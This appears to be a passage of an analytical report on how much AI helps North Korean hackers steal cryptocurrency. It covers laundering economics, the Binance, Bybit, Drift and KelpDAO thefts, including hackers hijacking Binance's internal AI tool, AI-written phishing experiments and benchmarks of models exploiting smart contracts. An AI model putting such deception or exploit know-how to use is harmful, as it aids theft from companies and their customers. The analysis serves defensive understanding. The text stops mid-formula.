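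A criminal gang has to pay its hackers enough to make up for the risk of prison and to keep them from leaving for a rival or an ordinary job. North Korea assigns people to the work, and foreign police can't reach them as long as they stay at home. Its launderers are more exposed. After a theft in June 2022, some of the coins went to a Russian in Argentina who ran a network for converting them, and the Argentine authorities seized $15 million in cash from him. The launderers presumably charge for this risk, so for North Korea much of the cost of law enforcement appears in c rather than K. An indictment alone doesn't always stop them. Wu Huihui, the broker indicted in 2023, was still converting stolen coins that October, according to 38 North.

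North Korea also needs foreign currency more than a gang does, because sanctions have closed most of its legal ways of earning it. The monitoring team's report put theft at a third of the country's foreign-currency income, according to Kim (2025) on a cryptocurrency news site. The UN panel's estimate was half. A state in this position may sell stolen coins for a third of their value because it has few other sources of dollars.

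This weakens the usual prediction from the economics of crime that thieves steal less when theft pays less. If more of its stolen funds were frozen, a government that needs to buy fuel and missile parts might attempt more thefts. The hackers' persistence against banks gives this some support, although their later move to cryptocurrency shows that returns matter to them. It is unclear how far returns would have to fall before the hackers stopped.

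Trading directly in stablecoins also lets the state avoid the broker and his discount. In 2024 a North Korean company tried to pay for Russian fuel in USDT, and arms officials agreed to sell portable air-defense missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in USDT. But the money stays in a stablecoin, which the issuer can freeze.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is the step that limits how much the whole operation yields. Improving any other step helps less than one would expect, and the computer designer Gene Amdahl gave a rule for how much less. Amdahl was writing in 1967 about computers with several processors, but the arithmetic applies to any work that has parts. If a step takes a share a of the total labour and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

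1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

A hypothetical operation needs 1,000 hours of work, 600 of them on one step. If AI makes that step ten times faster, it takes 60 hours and the total drops to 460, so the same staff can carry out about 2.2 times as many operations. Even if the step took no time, the other 400 hours would limit the increase to 2.5 times. The staff can reach 2.2 times only if the people freed from the faster step can do the slower ones. If they can't, the gain is smaller until the operation trains or hires more people for those steps.

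Labour takes up only part of the time an operation lasts. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, the accounts in Manila sat ready for nine months, which did not require full-time work. Suppose that five people do the 1,000 hours of work in five weeks, and that the operation also involves 40 weeks of waiting for a target to reply or an employee to log in. The tenfold improvement cuts the work to 2.3 weeks, but it shortens the whole operation by only 6%, from 45 weeks to a little over 42. The team can still carry out 2.2 times as many operations in a year, but only by running more of them at once, because each takes almost as long as before.

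Uplift is how much better an actor does with AI than the same actor would do without it. Evidence that a thief used AI is not enough to show uplift, because the thief might have done equally well by other means. For example, human brokers, many of them Chinese, worked around the clock to launder the Bybit money, according to a published analysis that Owen and També cite from ZeroShadow, a company that responds to cryptocurrency thefts. The monitoring team reported that the brokers had turned all of the money into ordinary currency within about seven months, presumably except for the few percent that had been frozen. Software that did the same job would give North Korea uplift only if it were faster or cheaper than those brokers, or got more of the money through.

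The size of the uplift also depends on whether one measures the speed of a single step, the number of operations or the income. In the invented operation, AI makes one step ten times faster but multiplies the number of operations by only 2.2. Income could grow by even less, because few companies hold billions of dollars in coins and more attempts would not increase their number. If all the additional operations went into thefts of ordinary size, losses from those thefts would rise from TRM's long-run figure of $370 million a year to about $800 million, while losses from the five giant thefts would stay at $910 million a year. Total losses would be 1.3 times as high. By contrast, AI that made thefts like the five largest twice as frequent would add $910 million a year, even if it saved no labour.

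AI's effect on income thus depends heavily on whether it helps with the steps that made the largest thefts possible. Most of the money stolen in recent years came from a few break-ins to the systems that companies use to control their keys, and the hackers often got in by first deceiving an employee. The most valuable thefts did not depend on failures in smart contracts, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft*.

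## Deceiving employees

In three of the best-documented thefts of 2025 and 2026, North Korean hackers reached the money by deceiving people who had special access to it or worked near those who did. This deception, called social engineering, takes fluent conversation and a lot of patience. Language models converse well and cost little to run for months, so this is one of the parts of a theft where AI is more likely to have helped. AI companies have seen North Koreans use their models for parts of this work, but nobody has shown that a large theft succeeded because of them. Most experiments on AI-written phishing also test something much easier than what the hackers did at Binance.

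### Binance

The attack on Binance began in June 2026, according to the incident report the company published on November 3. Markovic (2026) reports in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* that an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets wanted an AI tool for writing code but installed a doctored copy of a common developer program. Constantin (2026) writes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the engineer had found the doctored copy through a search engine. Binance's security staff noticed the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the hackers knew the engineer's job and who else worked on the wallets.

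In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job and whose profile on a recruitment platform mentioned Binance. Someone posing as a project director arranged interviews with a supposed personnel officer and then with the supposed chief executive of a nonexistent company. After a live video call, the engineer downloaded a coding test onto a Binance computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognize.

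On October 20 the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the computers of two more engineers. One was the engineer from June, whose new computer held a credential for running software on Binance's servers. Nine days later the hackers used stolen credentials to reach the service that signs withdrawals from the hot wallets. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued within hours of the theft, reported no evidence that any secret key had leaked. The hackers did not need a key, because the signing service approved the transfers.

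In *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*, Kobie (2026) says the hackers exploited a flaw in the AI tool, while Markovic quotes Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling". Neither explains what the tool was for or what it had access to. Binance can repair a flaw, but if the tool worked as designed and ran commands for whoever controlled an engineer's computer, any company whose AI tools have more access than the employees who use them has the same problem.

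The hackers misused Binance's own internal AI tool, which is not evidence that they brought AI with them. Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026) reports that Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, listed "AI techniques" among their methods, but he may have meant only the internal tool.

It is also unclear whether the hackers were targeting Binance in June. A tampered program that turns up in a search can infect anyone who looks for it, so the hackers may have learned only afterwards that they had infected a wallet engineer's computer. The September approach, by contrast, targeted one person. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a non-profit that helps cryptocurrency companies respond to attacks, dates the hackers' access to September, about eight weeks before the theft, according to EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About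 Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026).

Constantin reports that Binance publicly said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. This is a rare hint about the success rate, p. If one attempt succeeded and 57 failed, p would be below 2%. But a "threat" could be anything from a dubious job applicant to a real intrusion, and Binance may have counted the June infection among the 57 even though the hackers learned from it.

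### Bybit and Drift

The hackers got into Bybit through a developer at Safe, the company whose wallet software Bybit used. Safe and the security firm Mandiant found that the hackers had taken over the developer's laptop on February 4, 2025. The developer was one of very few people at Safe with elevated access. The investigators thought social engineering was the likely reason the laptop had run an infected project, but the hackers had deleted much of the evidence.

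The hackers spent about two weeks studying Safe's systems and then altered the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transfers. On February 21, several people at Bybit, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved what looked like a routine transfer out of a cold wallet. Five days later, the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor in a statement that covered the laundering but did not explain the break-in.

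The approach to the DeFi platform Drift was slower and more personal. By Drift's account, people claiming to represent a trading firm introduced themselves to its contributors at a cryptocurrency conference in the autumn of 2025. Over about six months, they met contributors again at conferences in several countries, discussed trading strategies in a group chat and deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the platform. Drift suspects that these people infected contributors' devices with software they shared during that time.

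On April 1, 2026, the hackers took $285 million, using approvals they had obtained in advance from people who controlled Drift's settings. The deposit they had made to gain credibility was less than 0.4% of that sum. Drift said the people who came to the meetings were not North Korean, so the hackers must have used intermediaries.

In all three cases the hackers focused on a handful of people and took their time. The 17 days between the infection of the laptop at Safe and the theft were quick by their standards. According to EconoTimes, SEAL estimates that in other thefts in 2026 the hackers spent six weeks inside Bitget, six in the KelpDAO case and about three at another victim, AFX. These figures cover only the time after the hackers had access, and at Drift they did most of the work before they got in.

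At Binance and Drift, the hackers also talked to their targets live, which let them answer doubts as they arose. Too little is known about the first contact at Safe to say whether they did the same there. Some of the preparation can be used for more than one target. SEAL has linked TraderTraitor to at least four shell companies used in this year's fake recruitment.

Other North Korean hackers target many more people. In an article on the Binance report, SEAL compares TraderTraitor with Contagious Interview, a campaign that sends infected coding tests to large numbers of software developers. The ruses look alike, so reports of "fake job interviews" can refer to either a mass campaign or a months-long effort to deceive one engineer. AI could help with the two in different ways.

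### What AI companies have seen

The most direct evidence of North Korean AI use comes from companies that run the models, since they can read what their users ask. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's threat analysts reported that North Korean hackers used its Gemini model to research possible targets, get help with code and draft cover letters for job applications. Google concluded that such groups were working faster but had not gained new abilities. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts with possible links to North Korean hackers. The users of those accounts had asked about cryptocurrency and sought help with programming.

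Later reports describe uses closer to the deception itself. In November 2025, Google reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, which steals cryptocurrency, had used Gemini to write lures and other messages. Some were in Spanish, including excuses and requests to reschedule a meeting. Someone posing as a business contact has to write many such routine messages over several months, and badly written ones can expose the deception. In February 2026, Google reported that another North Korean group, whose hackers often pose as recruiters, had used Gemini to profile defense and security companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries.

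Evidence for the use of faked faces and voices is more mixed. Microsoft reported in *Jasper Sleet* (2025) that North Koreans seeking remote jobs under false identities had used AI to alter photographs and had experimented with voice-changing software. Microsoft had not seen them combine AI voice and video in interviews. Google observed UNC1069 using faked images and video of people in the cryptocurrency industry.

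In a case that Mandiant described in February 2026, a victim reported seeing what seemed to be a deepfake (an AI-made imitation) of another company's chief executive in a video meeting. Mandiant could not recover evidence to confirm that the hackers had used AI. The FaceStealer hackers also had genuine webcam recordings of earlier victims. A deepfake adds little when such a recording is enough to deceive the target.

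These reports probably understate how much North Koreans use AI. Each company sees only the use of its own models, and hackers can run freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no provider can monitor them. The reports also don't establish how much AI helped. The clearest sign that it did comes from the remote workers. Some seemed unable to write professional English or do basic technical work without AI, according to Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025. The Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reports described here all appeared before the Drift and Binance thefts, and none links the AI use it describes to the Bybit theft.

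### What experts infer about the recent thefts

On November 2, 2026, Bloomberg reported that security experts believed AI had helped North Korean hackers in recent thefts, including the one from Binance. According to Constantin's (2026) summary, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, the experts pointed to the growing complexity and precision of the attacks and thought the hackers might be using models to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees. Bloomberg presented this as the experts' assessment, and nobody has confirmed it, although Constantin's headline states that the hackers used AI as fact.

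The same thing happened on a larger scale in an AI incident database maintained by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. One summary there, *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), asserts that North Korean groups used AI for social engineering, deepfakes and automated scanning in attacks that led to the Drift and KelpDAO thefts. Another, *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026), describes a much smaller theft from a wallet company. Both are labeled "AI generated" and carry a notice that they do not represent the OECD's official views. Neither should count as separate evidence.

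An attack's complexity and precision are weak evidence that the attackers used AI. North Korean hackers spent sixteen months preparing the Bangladesh Bank theft, years before useful language models existed. The size of the Binance theft is also weak evidence, since it reflects how much Binance kept in its hot wallets. TRM Labs' researchers suggested in April that AI may have helped in attacks that involved weeks of manipulation, but those attacks also involved in-person meetings.

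Google and OpenAI saw North Korean hackers using models for research and messages in 2025. The models have improved since, and there is no obvious reason for the hackers to have stopped, so they likely used AI somewhere in the preparation for Drift or Binance. There is little public evidence on whether either theft would have failed without it.

### Experiments with phishing and persuasion

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link, run a program or give up a password. The best-known experiment with AI phishing is now mainly of historical interest. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers. When an AI system researched each recipient and wrote the email, 54% clicked, the same rate as for emails by human experts. The rate for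 a generic phishing email was 12%. The experts needed about 34 minutes per message, while a person checking the AI's work needed less than three.

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has compared how well AI and its own human specialists phish its customers' employees. Its AI system was 31% less effective than the specialists in 2023, 10% less effective in November 2024 and 24% more effective in March 2025. These figures are relative, and the company benefits from alarm about phishing. But it used the same kind of comparison each time, so the trend is more informative than any single result.

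Success depends heavily on who receives the message and what it offers. For *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam* (2025), Reuters and Heiding tested emails written by commercial chatbots on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The emails were not tailored to each recipient, which is probably much of the reason the rate was lower than 54%.

Two studies tested conversations, which are closer to what the hackers do. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), 1,242 people took a quiz while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who tried to steer their answers. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) studied romance scams, in which criminals build trust by text message before asking for money. Volunteers chatted for a week with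 a human operator or an AI system, without being told which, and then received a harmless request.

| Experiment | Participants | Contact | Success means | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | One tailored email | Clicking a link | 54% | 54% |
| Reuters | 108 | Untailored email | Clicking a link | About 11% | Not tested |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 1,242 | Chat during a quiz | Giving the answer the persuader wanted | About 68% | About 60% |
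| Gressel and colleagues | A small group | A week of text chat | Complying with a request | 46% | 18% |

Personal details about the target may matter less than expected. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion, while conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message. But the study was about political opinions, and a fake recruiter needs to know what job an engineer has and might want. A false offer that gets those wrong will probably fail at the first message.

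### From mass email to one engineer

The time saved in these experiments matters far more for mass phishing than for an attack like the one on Binance. At about 31 minutes saved per message, a campaign that sends 10,000 tailored emails saves over 5,000 hours. A campaign that sends 200 messages to one engineer saves at most about 100 hours, and in practice much less, because nobody has to research the target again for each message. Even the cost of 100 hours of work is tiny compared with a theft of $6 billion.

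Quality could matter more than cost. If hackers approach n employees of a company, and each has the same independent chance q of installing what the hackers send, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 20 employees and a q of 1%, the chance is 18%. If better messages raise q to 2%, the chance rises to 33%. Raising q from 10% to 20% increases the chance only from 88% to 99%. Better deception therefore improves the hackers' chances most, in relative terms, against companies whose employees are hard to fool. Approaching 40 people instead of 20 has about the same effect as doubling a small q, and AI makes that cheaper too. The formula overstates the hackers' chances, because a company that catches one approach can warn everyone else.

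None of the experiments measures q for a wallet engineer. Clicking a link takes a second, while the Binance engineer sat through several interviews and then ran a stranger's code on a work computer. An engineer like this is presumably warier than the average volunteer, though perhaps not when hoping for a better job. The experiment by Gressel and colleagues comes closest, with a week of contact and an actual request, and its result favors AI by a wide margin. But the sample was small, the request was harmless, and the AI didn't have to show a face because the contact was by text chat.

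The later stages of these operations are also harder to automate than the messages. AI could write to engineers in good English, coach someone posing as a chief executive to answer technical questions, and perhaps generate the face on a video call. North Korea could then use people who lack the English or manner for these calls, which could increase the number of serious attempts. But AI could not have attended the conferences where the hackers met Drift's contributors. If companies stop trusting video calls and insist on meeting in person, hackers will need more intermediaries like those used against Drift, who cost money and can be arrested.

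### What one deceived employee can reach

Training employees to spot phishing helps less than most companies hope. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system through ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Trained employees failed only 1.7% less often than untrained ones, and by the end more than half of employees had clicked at least one phishing link.

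Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had publicly warned cryptocurrency companies about North Koreans who pose as recruiters and send infected coding assignments, and had urged the companies to train staff not to download unknown files, according to Digital Money Box's *Binance Founder CZ Warns of North Korean Hackers*.

The malware on a Binance engineer's laptop was detected in June, and Binance removed it by replacing the laptop, but the hackers still knew who worked on the wallets. A company in that position can treat the people whose names have leaked as the next likely targets and monitor their computers more closely. It is not publicly known whether Binance did this. In October, the hackers took over two people's computers, including that of the engineer whose laptop had been replaced.

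Separating duties, so that no single person can move the money, is a stronger defense in principle. Bybit required several people to approve a transfer from its cold wallet, but they all relied on the same supplier's web page to see what they were approving, so the hackers had to falsify only that page. Drift also divided control among several people, but the hackers collected enough of their approvals in advance. Additional signers add much less protection if they don't each check the transfer on a device or program that the others don't share.

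At Binance, the path from the job applicant's computer to the signing service ran through two colleagues' machines and an AI tool. Each of those links made more employees worth deceiving. Hackers have five people to target if only five engineers' computers can lead to the wallets, but hundreds if any developer's computer can lead to those five. Cutting the links lowers n in the formula even if no one becomes harder to fool, and it works equally well against lures written by people and by AI.

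*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. Yi He, the other co-chief executive, said on November 28 that the company had loosened some permissions during its push to adopt AI earlier in the year and would tighten them again. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that employees will get only the information their jobs require. Binance is also setting up isolated environments on company devices that can raise an alert, running mock social-engineering attacks and bringing in three outside firms for audits.

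In that account, he did not say that the loosened permissions had helped the hackers, but the role of the internal AI tool makes this a reasonable suspicion. Giving an AI assistant access to more systems makes it more useful to employees, and also to a thief who hijacks it. Companies that adopt such tools quickly may therefore be helping hackers more than the hackers' own use of AI does.

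## Finding flaws in software

Hackers can also reach the money through a flaw in the software that guards it. AI models have become much better at finding and exploiting such flaws, and several groups of researchers have estimated how much money the models could steal. But North Korea has stolen most of its money without exploiting a newly found flaw in a smart contract. A better ability to find flaws would raise its income mainly by adding a kind of theft it rarely commits today.

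### How much of the stolen money depended on flaws

According to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026), attackers of all kinds stole $972 million in 207 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026. In 125 of the hacks, they used flaws in smart contracts. But about 76% of the money came from the roughly 15% of incidents that TRM calls infrastructure and operational compromises, in which thieves take over the credentials or signing systems that control the funds. Another $24 million came from a robbery by physical force. That leaves at most $209 million for the contract flaws, or about $1.7 million per exploit.

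Other firms that track these thefts report a similar split. For the same six months, the security company Blockaid attributes about $789 million, or 74% of the total, to attacks on credentials, keys, signing systems and servers, according to Unchained (2026). Immunefi, which runs reward programs for people who report flaws, also found that the worst damage increasingly comes from attacks on infrastructure and from stolen keys, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). Chainalysis told The Record that a few large compromises of secret keys at centralized services shaped the 2025 totals.

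This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the thefts from KelpDAO and Drift dominate every count for 2026 up to June. If TRM had classed the KelpDAO theft as a contract flaw, the infrastructure share would have been 46% instead of 76%.

The evidence on North Korea alone covers more years. The five largest thefts in TRM Labs' long-run count were all infrastructure compromises, and together with the KelpDAO and Drift thefts they make up about 76% of the total. The hackers' main way in over nearly a decade "has rarely been code", according to *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026).

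These categories cover only flaws in contracts. A theft that TRM classes as an infrastructure attack can still involve a flaw in ordinary software. If Kobie is right, the hackers in the Binance theft exploited such a flaw in an internal AI tool. Contract flaws can also cause large losses. In November 2025 attackers drained more than $100 million from Balancer, a DeFi trading service, through an error in how its contracts rounded numbers, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025).

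### KelpDAO

KelpDAO is a DeFi platform whose token, rsETH, moves between blockchains over a bridge. One blockchain can't directly read data from another, so the bridge relies on outside verifiers to confirm that tokens have left one chain before it releases them on the other. KelpDAO used a single verifier, which belonged to LayerZero Labs, the company behind the bridge's messaging system.

According to LayerZero (2026), the theft began on March 6, 2026, when hackers deceived one of the company's developers and used the developer's access to get into its cloud servers. They tampered with the ones that supplied the verifier with information. On April 18 the verifier confirmed a transfer that had never happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

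TRM's classification is reasonable because the contract worked as designed, and its settings required only one valid confirmation. Searching the contract's code for new flaws would not have prevented the theft, but a review of its settings might have, if the reviewer had questioned why so much money depended on one verifier.

The two companies disagree about who was responsible for that choice. KelpDAO argued in April that a single verifier was LayerZero's default, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). LayerZero replied in its full report that KelpDAO had once required two verifiers and then switched to one. Both statements may be true. LayerZero no longer lets any application rely on its verifier alone.

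Mandiant and CrowdStrike, the security firms that investigated for LayerZero, attribute the theft to North Korea with high confidence and to TraderTraitor with medium confidence. The FBI also blames TraderTraitor, according to Greig.

### Tests that put a price on flaws

A smart contract holds money directly, so researchers can price a flaw by attacking a private copy of the blockchain and counting the proceeds. Gervais and Zhou (2025) ran the first of the main tests, in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*. They used past thefts to test A1, a system that lets a language model read a contract, write an attack and correct it after a failed attempt. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, built in a project of Anthropic and the research training program MATS. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, repeated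 the SCONE-bench test with newer thefts and a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test, developed with the investment firm Paradigm, in which models try to detect, patch and exploit flaws that experts found in code audits. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) checked whether the results hold for real thefts that happened after the models were released. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection, with 541 past thefts, and uses 200 of them to test exploitation.

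| Test | Data | What counts as success | Result and simulated value | Model cost per run | How it separates unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, Gervais and Zhou | 36 thefts, 2021 to 2025 | Any profit | 26 of 36 by six models together; $9.33 million | $0.01 to $3.59 | Marks thefts later than a model's training data |
| SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues | 405 contracts robbed from 2020 to 2025 | Profit of at least 0.1 ether or BNB (another coin) within an hour | 207 by ten models together; $550.1 million | – | Does not |
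| SCONE-bench, recent thefts | 34 of the 405 | Same | 19 by three models together; $4.6 million | – | Uses only thefts later than the training data |
| SCONE-bench, new contracts | 2,849 contracts | Same | Two flaws; $3,694 | $1.22 | Uses contracts with no known flaw |
| SCONE-bench 2026, Cheng and colleagues | 12 thefts reported in 2026 | Profit | All 12 by one model, with eight tries at each; $35 million | – | Uses only thefts later than the training data |
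| EVMbench, OpenAI | 117 flaws from 40 audits | Draining the funds | 71.0% by the best model; not priced | – | Does not; the flaws were public |
| Re-test, Peng and colleagues | 22 thefts after mid-February 2026 | Net profit | None in 110 attempts | – | Uses only thefts later than the models' release |
| CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues | 200 thefts | Share of the real thief's profit | 43.7% on average for the best model; $57.4 million | $2.39 | Dates each theft, but tells the model where the flaw is |

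Separating known from unknown flaws matters because a model may have read about an old theft during training. This is a serious problem for EVMbench. OpenZeppelin (2026), an auditing firm, pointed out that most of the flaws it tests came from public audits of 2024 and 2025, which the best models had probably seen. The firm also found at least four supposedly severe flaws in the benchmark that nobody could exploit. Auditing firms have an interest in doubting automated auditors, but OpenZeppelin explained each case in enough detail for others to check.

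SCONE-bench is more convincing on this point. The models it tested succeeded on 56% of the recent thefts and 51% of the whole set, so remembering past thefts can't explain most of their success. The two flaws they found in new contracts are even stronger evidence. A real attacker independently found one of them four days later and took about $1,000.

By contrast, all 110 attempts by Peng and colleagues failed, even though the best model had detected 65% of the flaws. The difference is probably due to the conditions. In SCONE-bench, the models started with the source code, useful data, a tool for trading at the best price, and a million coins. Peng and colleagues made the models gather the data and prepare the coins themselves, without hints. Their experiments also ended in early March 2026, before Mythos Preview succeeded on every theft in the updated SCONE-bench.

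Testing AI on its own may understate how much it could help a state with trained hackers. Peng and colleagues cite an EVMbench experiment in which hints from people raised one model's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. A skilled hacker could supply some of this help, but probably not all of it, because the hints in a test come from someone who already knows the answer.

Huang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In simulation, it made $44.7 million at 37 cents per case, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made $57.4 million at $2.39 per case. The gap in simulated earnings is small enough that blocking North Koreans from the best commercial models would not deny them much of this ability.

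### Why simulated value is not income

Most of these tests use contracts that thieves have already robbed. A real attacker doesn't know which contracts have a flaw and has to pay for all the searches that find nothing. Xiao and colleagues make this point about their own $550.1 million result. In their experiment on new contracts, search costs used up nearly all the proceeds. Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476 and yielded $3,694, a profit of $218.

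Xiao and colleagues selected those contracts from 9.4 million deployed on one blockchain in six months, keeping only actively traded tokens with public source code and at least $1,000 available for trading. At the same rate, exploiting a full year of such contracts would have earned about $436. Newer models would find more flaws at lower cost, but they could not take more money than the contracts held. Xiao and colleagues found that proceeds depended mainly on how much money a contract held and did not correlate meaningfully with the exploit's complexity.

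The simulated totals also depend on very few cases. One theft from 2021 supplied $8.59 million of A1's $9.33 million, and two thefts supplied 92% of the value in SCONE-bench's recent set. The three latest thefts in the A1 data, all from after the training cutoff of a model that reproduced them, were worth about $78,000 together. Cheng and colleagues report that simulated revenue has lately doubled every 0.7 months. That growth reflects real progress, but it rests on too few thefts to be a good basis for forecasting income.

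Real attackers also compete, because each pool of money can be stolen only once. The simulations leave out both these rivals and rescuers. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the funds exposed by one of their two new flaws, an anonymous volunteer withdrew the money and returned it to its owners. Thieves who succeed must then launder the coins, so the income formula's frozen share and launderers' cut still apply.

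Losses from real contract exploits are a better measure of the stakes. If North Korea had carried out every contract exploit in the first half of 2026, it would have gained at most $209 million, about 3% of what it took from Binance. A new flaw in one of the largest contracts could be worth more than all of those exploits together, because smart contracts routinely hold more than $100 billion in assets, according to OpenAI. But OpenAI notes that experts examine heavily used contracts much more closely than the ones in its test.

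Cheap AI could explain the rise in the number of hacks. TRM counted 83 in the first half of 2025 and 207 a year later, with a median loss of only $219,000. Contract exploits made up most of the increase. TRM attributes the rise to there being more contracts to attack, and the figures alone can't separate the two causes. TRM also regards North Korea's large thefts as a different kind of operation.

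### Flaws in ordinary software

Exchanges run mostly on ordinary software, such as browsers, operating systems and servers. Cheng and colleagues report two tests of whether models can turn a known flaw in such software into a working attack. ExploitBench has 41 flaws from the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases, and the other models did so in none under the same conditions. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, including some from the core of the Linux operating system. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within two hours, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on 15.

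These tests measure how well models exploit flaws rather than find them, and ExploitGym's main results come from runs with some defenses switched off. The tests also date from May 2026, so they understate what the best models can do now. Cheng and colleagues then expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

Such abilities could replace some of the deception. At Binance and LayerZero, the hackers had to persuade someone to run a program. An unknown flaw in a browser might have made that unnecessary. One North Korean group has already exploited unknown flaws in Chromium, the software on which Chrome is built, according to *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*. North Korean hackers still hold fake job interviews, which suggests that such flaws have been scarce or that interviews work well enough. AI could make the flaws easier to find. The hackers would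 still have to get from the first computer to the signing system, which took them weeks at both Binance and LayerZero.

Evidence that North Korea already uses AI to find flaws is thin. The experts in Constantin's article believed it might, but had no confirmation. According to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026), TRM Labs thought the hackers behind the April thefts appeared to have used AI to select targets and design exploits. The summary of LayerZero's investigation into the KelpDAO theft describes a deceived developer and tampered servers, and doesn't mention AI. AI may have helped the hackers understand how the bridge worked, but skilled people could have learned that from public documents.

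AI may also find weaknesses in cryptography, but a weakness in one signature scheme would endanger Bitcoin or Ethereum wallets only if they used that scheme or one built on the same mathematics. Even a weakness that didn't affect them would be a good reason to have AI attack any new scheme before wallets adopt it.

### What defenders can do with the same models

A developer can run a model on a contract before releasing it. In the study by Peng and colleagues, all or nearly all models detected the flaw exploited in 6 of the 22 real thefts, so a cheap check would probably have caught those flaws in advance. The best model found only 47.5% of the EVMbench flaws. Peng and colleagues recommend such checks as a first pass before review by human auditors, who know what the contract is meant to do and can reject false alarms.

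Repairing a flaw is harder for models than exploiting it. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5's patches blocked the original attack in 48% of cases, but only 23% also left every legitimate transaction working. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 99% of the attacks but kept normal use intact in only 1%. A patch could block an attack by stopping all customers from withdrawing money, for example, but no company could use it. The models were also given the flaw's location and the record of the attack, which a developer looking for unknown flaws would not have.

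Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing with a memory error, whatever input it receives. A computer checks every step of the proof. The work has been too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. Language models could speed up the work by writing the proofs, and the computer would reject any wrong steps.

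A proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. Proving that KelpDAO's contract released tokens after one valid confirmation would not have prevented the theft, because the contract did exactly that. Runtime Verification (2026), a company that does this kind of work, argues that the theft shows the need for formal modeling. A model of the whole bridge could have exposed the danger, but only if the people building the model had asked what would happen when the one verifier was wrong.

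### Who gains when both sides search

Public source code used to favor defenders, according to *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026), because they often spent more expert time on a smart contract than any attacker could justify. AI removes much of that advantage by making it cheap to search for flaws. An attacker needs only one profitable flaw and can have the model test possible attacks in simulation, while defenders must check every flaw the model reports.

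Gervais and Zhou put numbers on this. If one contract in a thousand has a flaw of the kind they studied, the average cost of finding one is

cost per run ÷ (share of contracts with a flaw × chance of success)

For their most expensive model, which costs $3.59 per run and succeeds 63% of the time, this gives about $5,700. They estimate that an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000 and a defender when it is worth $60,000. The tenfold gap fits a defender who is an outside researcher and receives a tenth of the sum at risk as a reward. A company that scans its own contract stands to lose the whole sum, so it breaks even at about the same value as an attacker. The disadvantage therefore falls mainly on outsiders who search other people's code for rewards.

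Better tools for both sides don't necessarily help the attacker. Suppose a contract has m flaws, the defender finds and fixes each with probability d, and the attacker then searches for what is left and finds each remaining flaw with probability a. If the searches are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ᵐ

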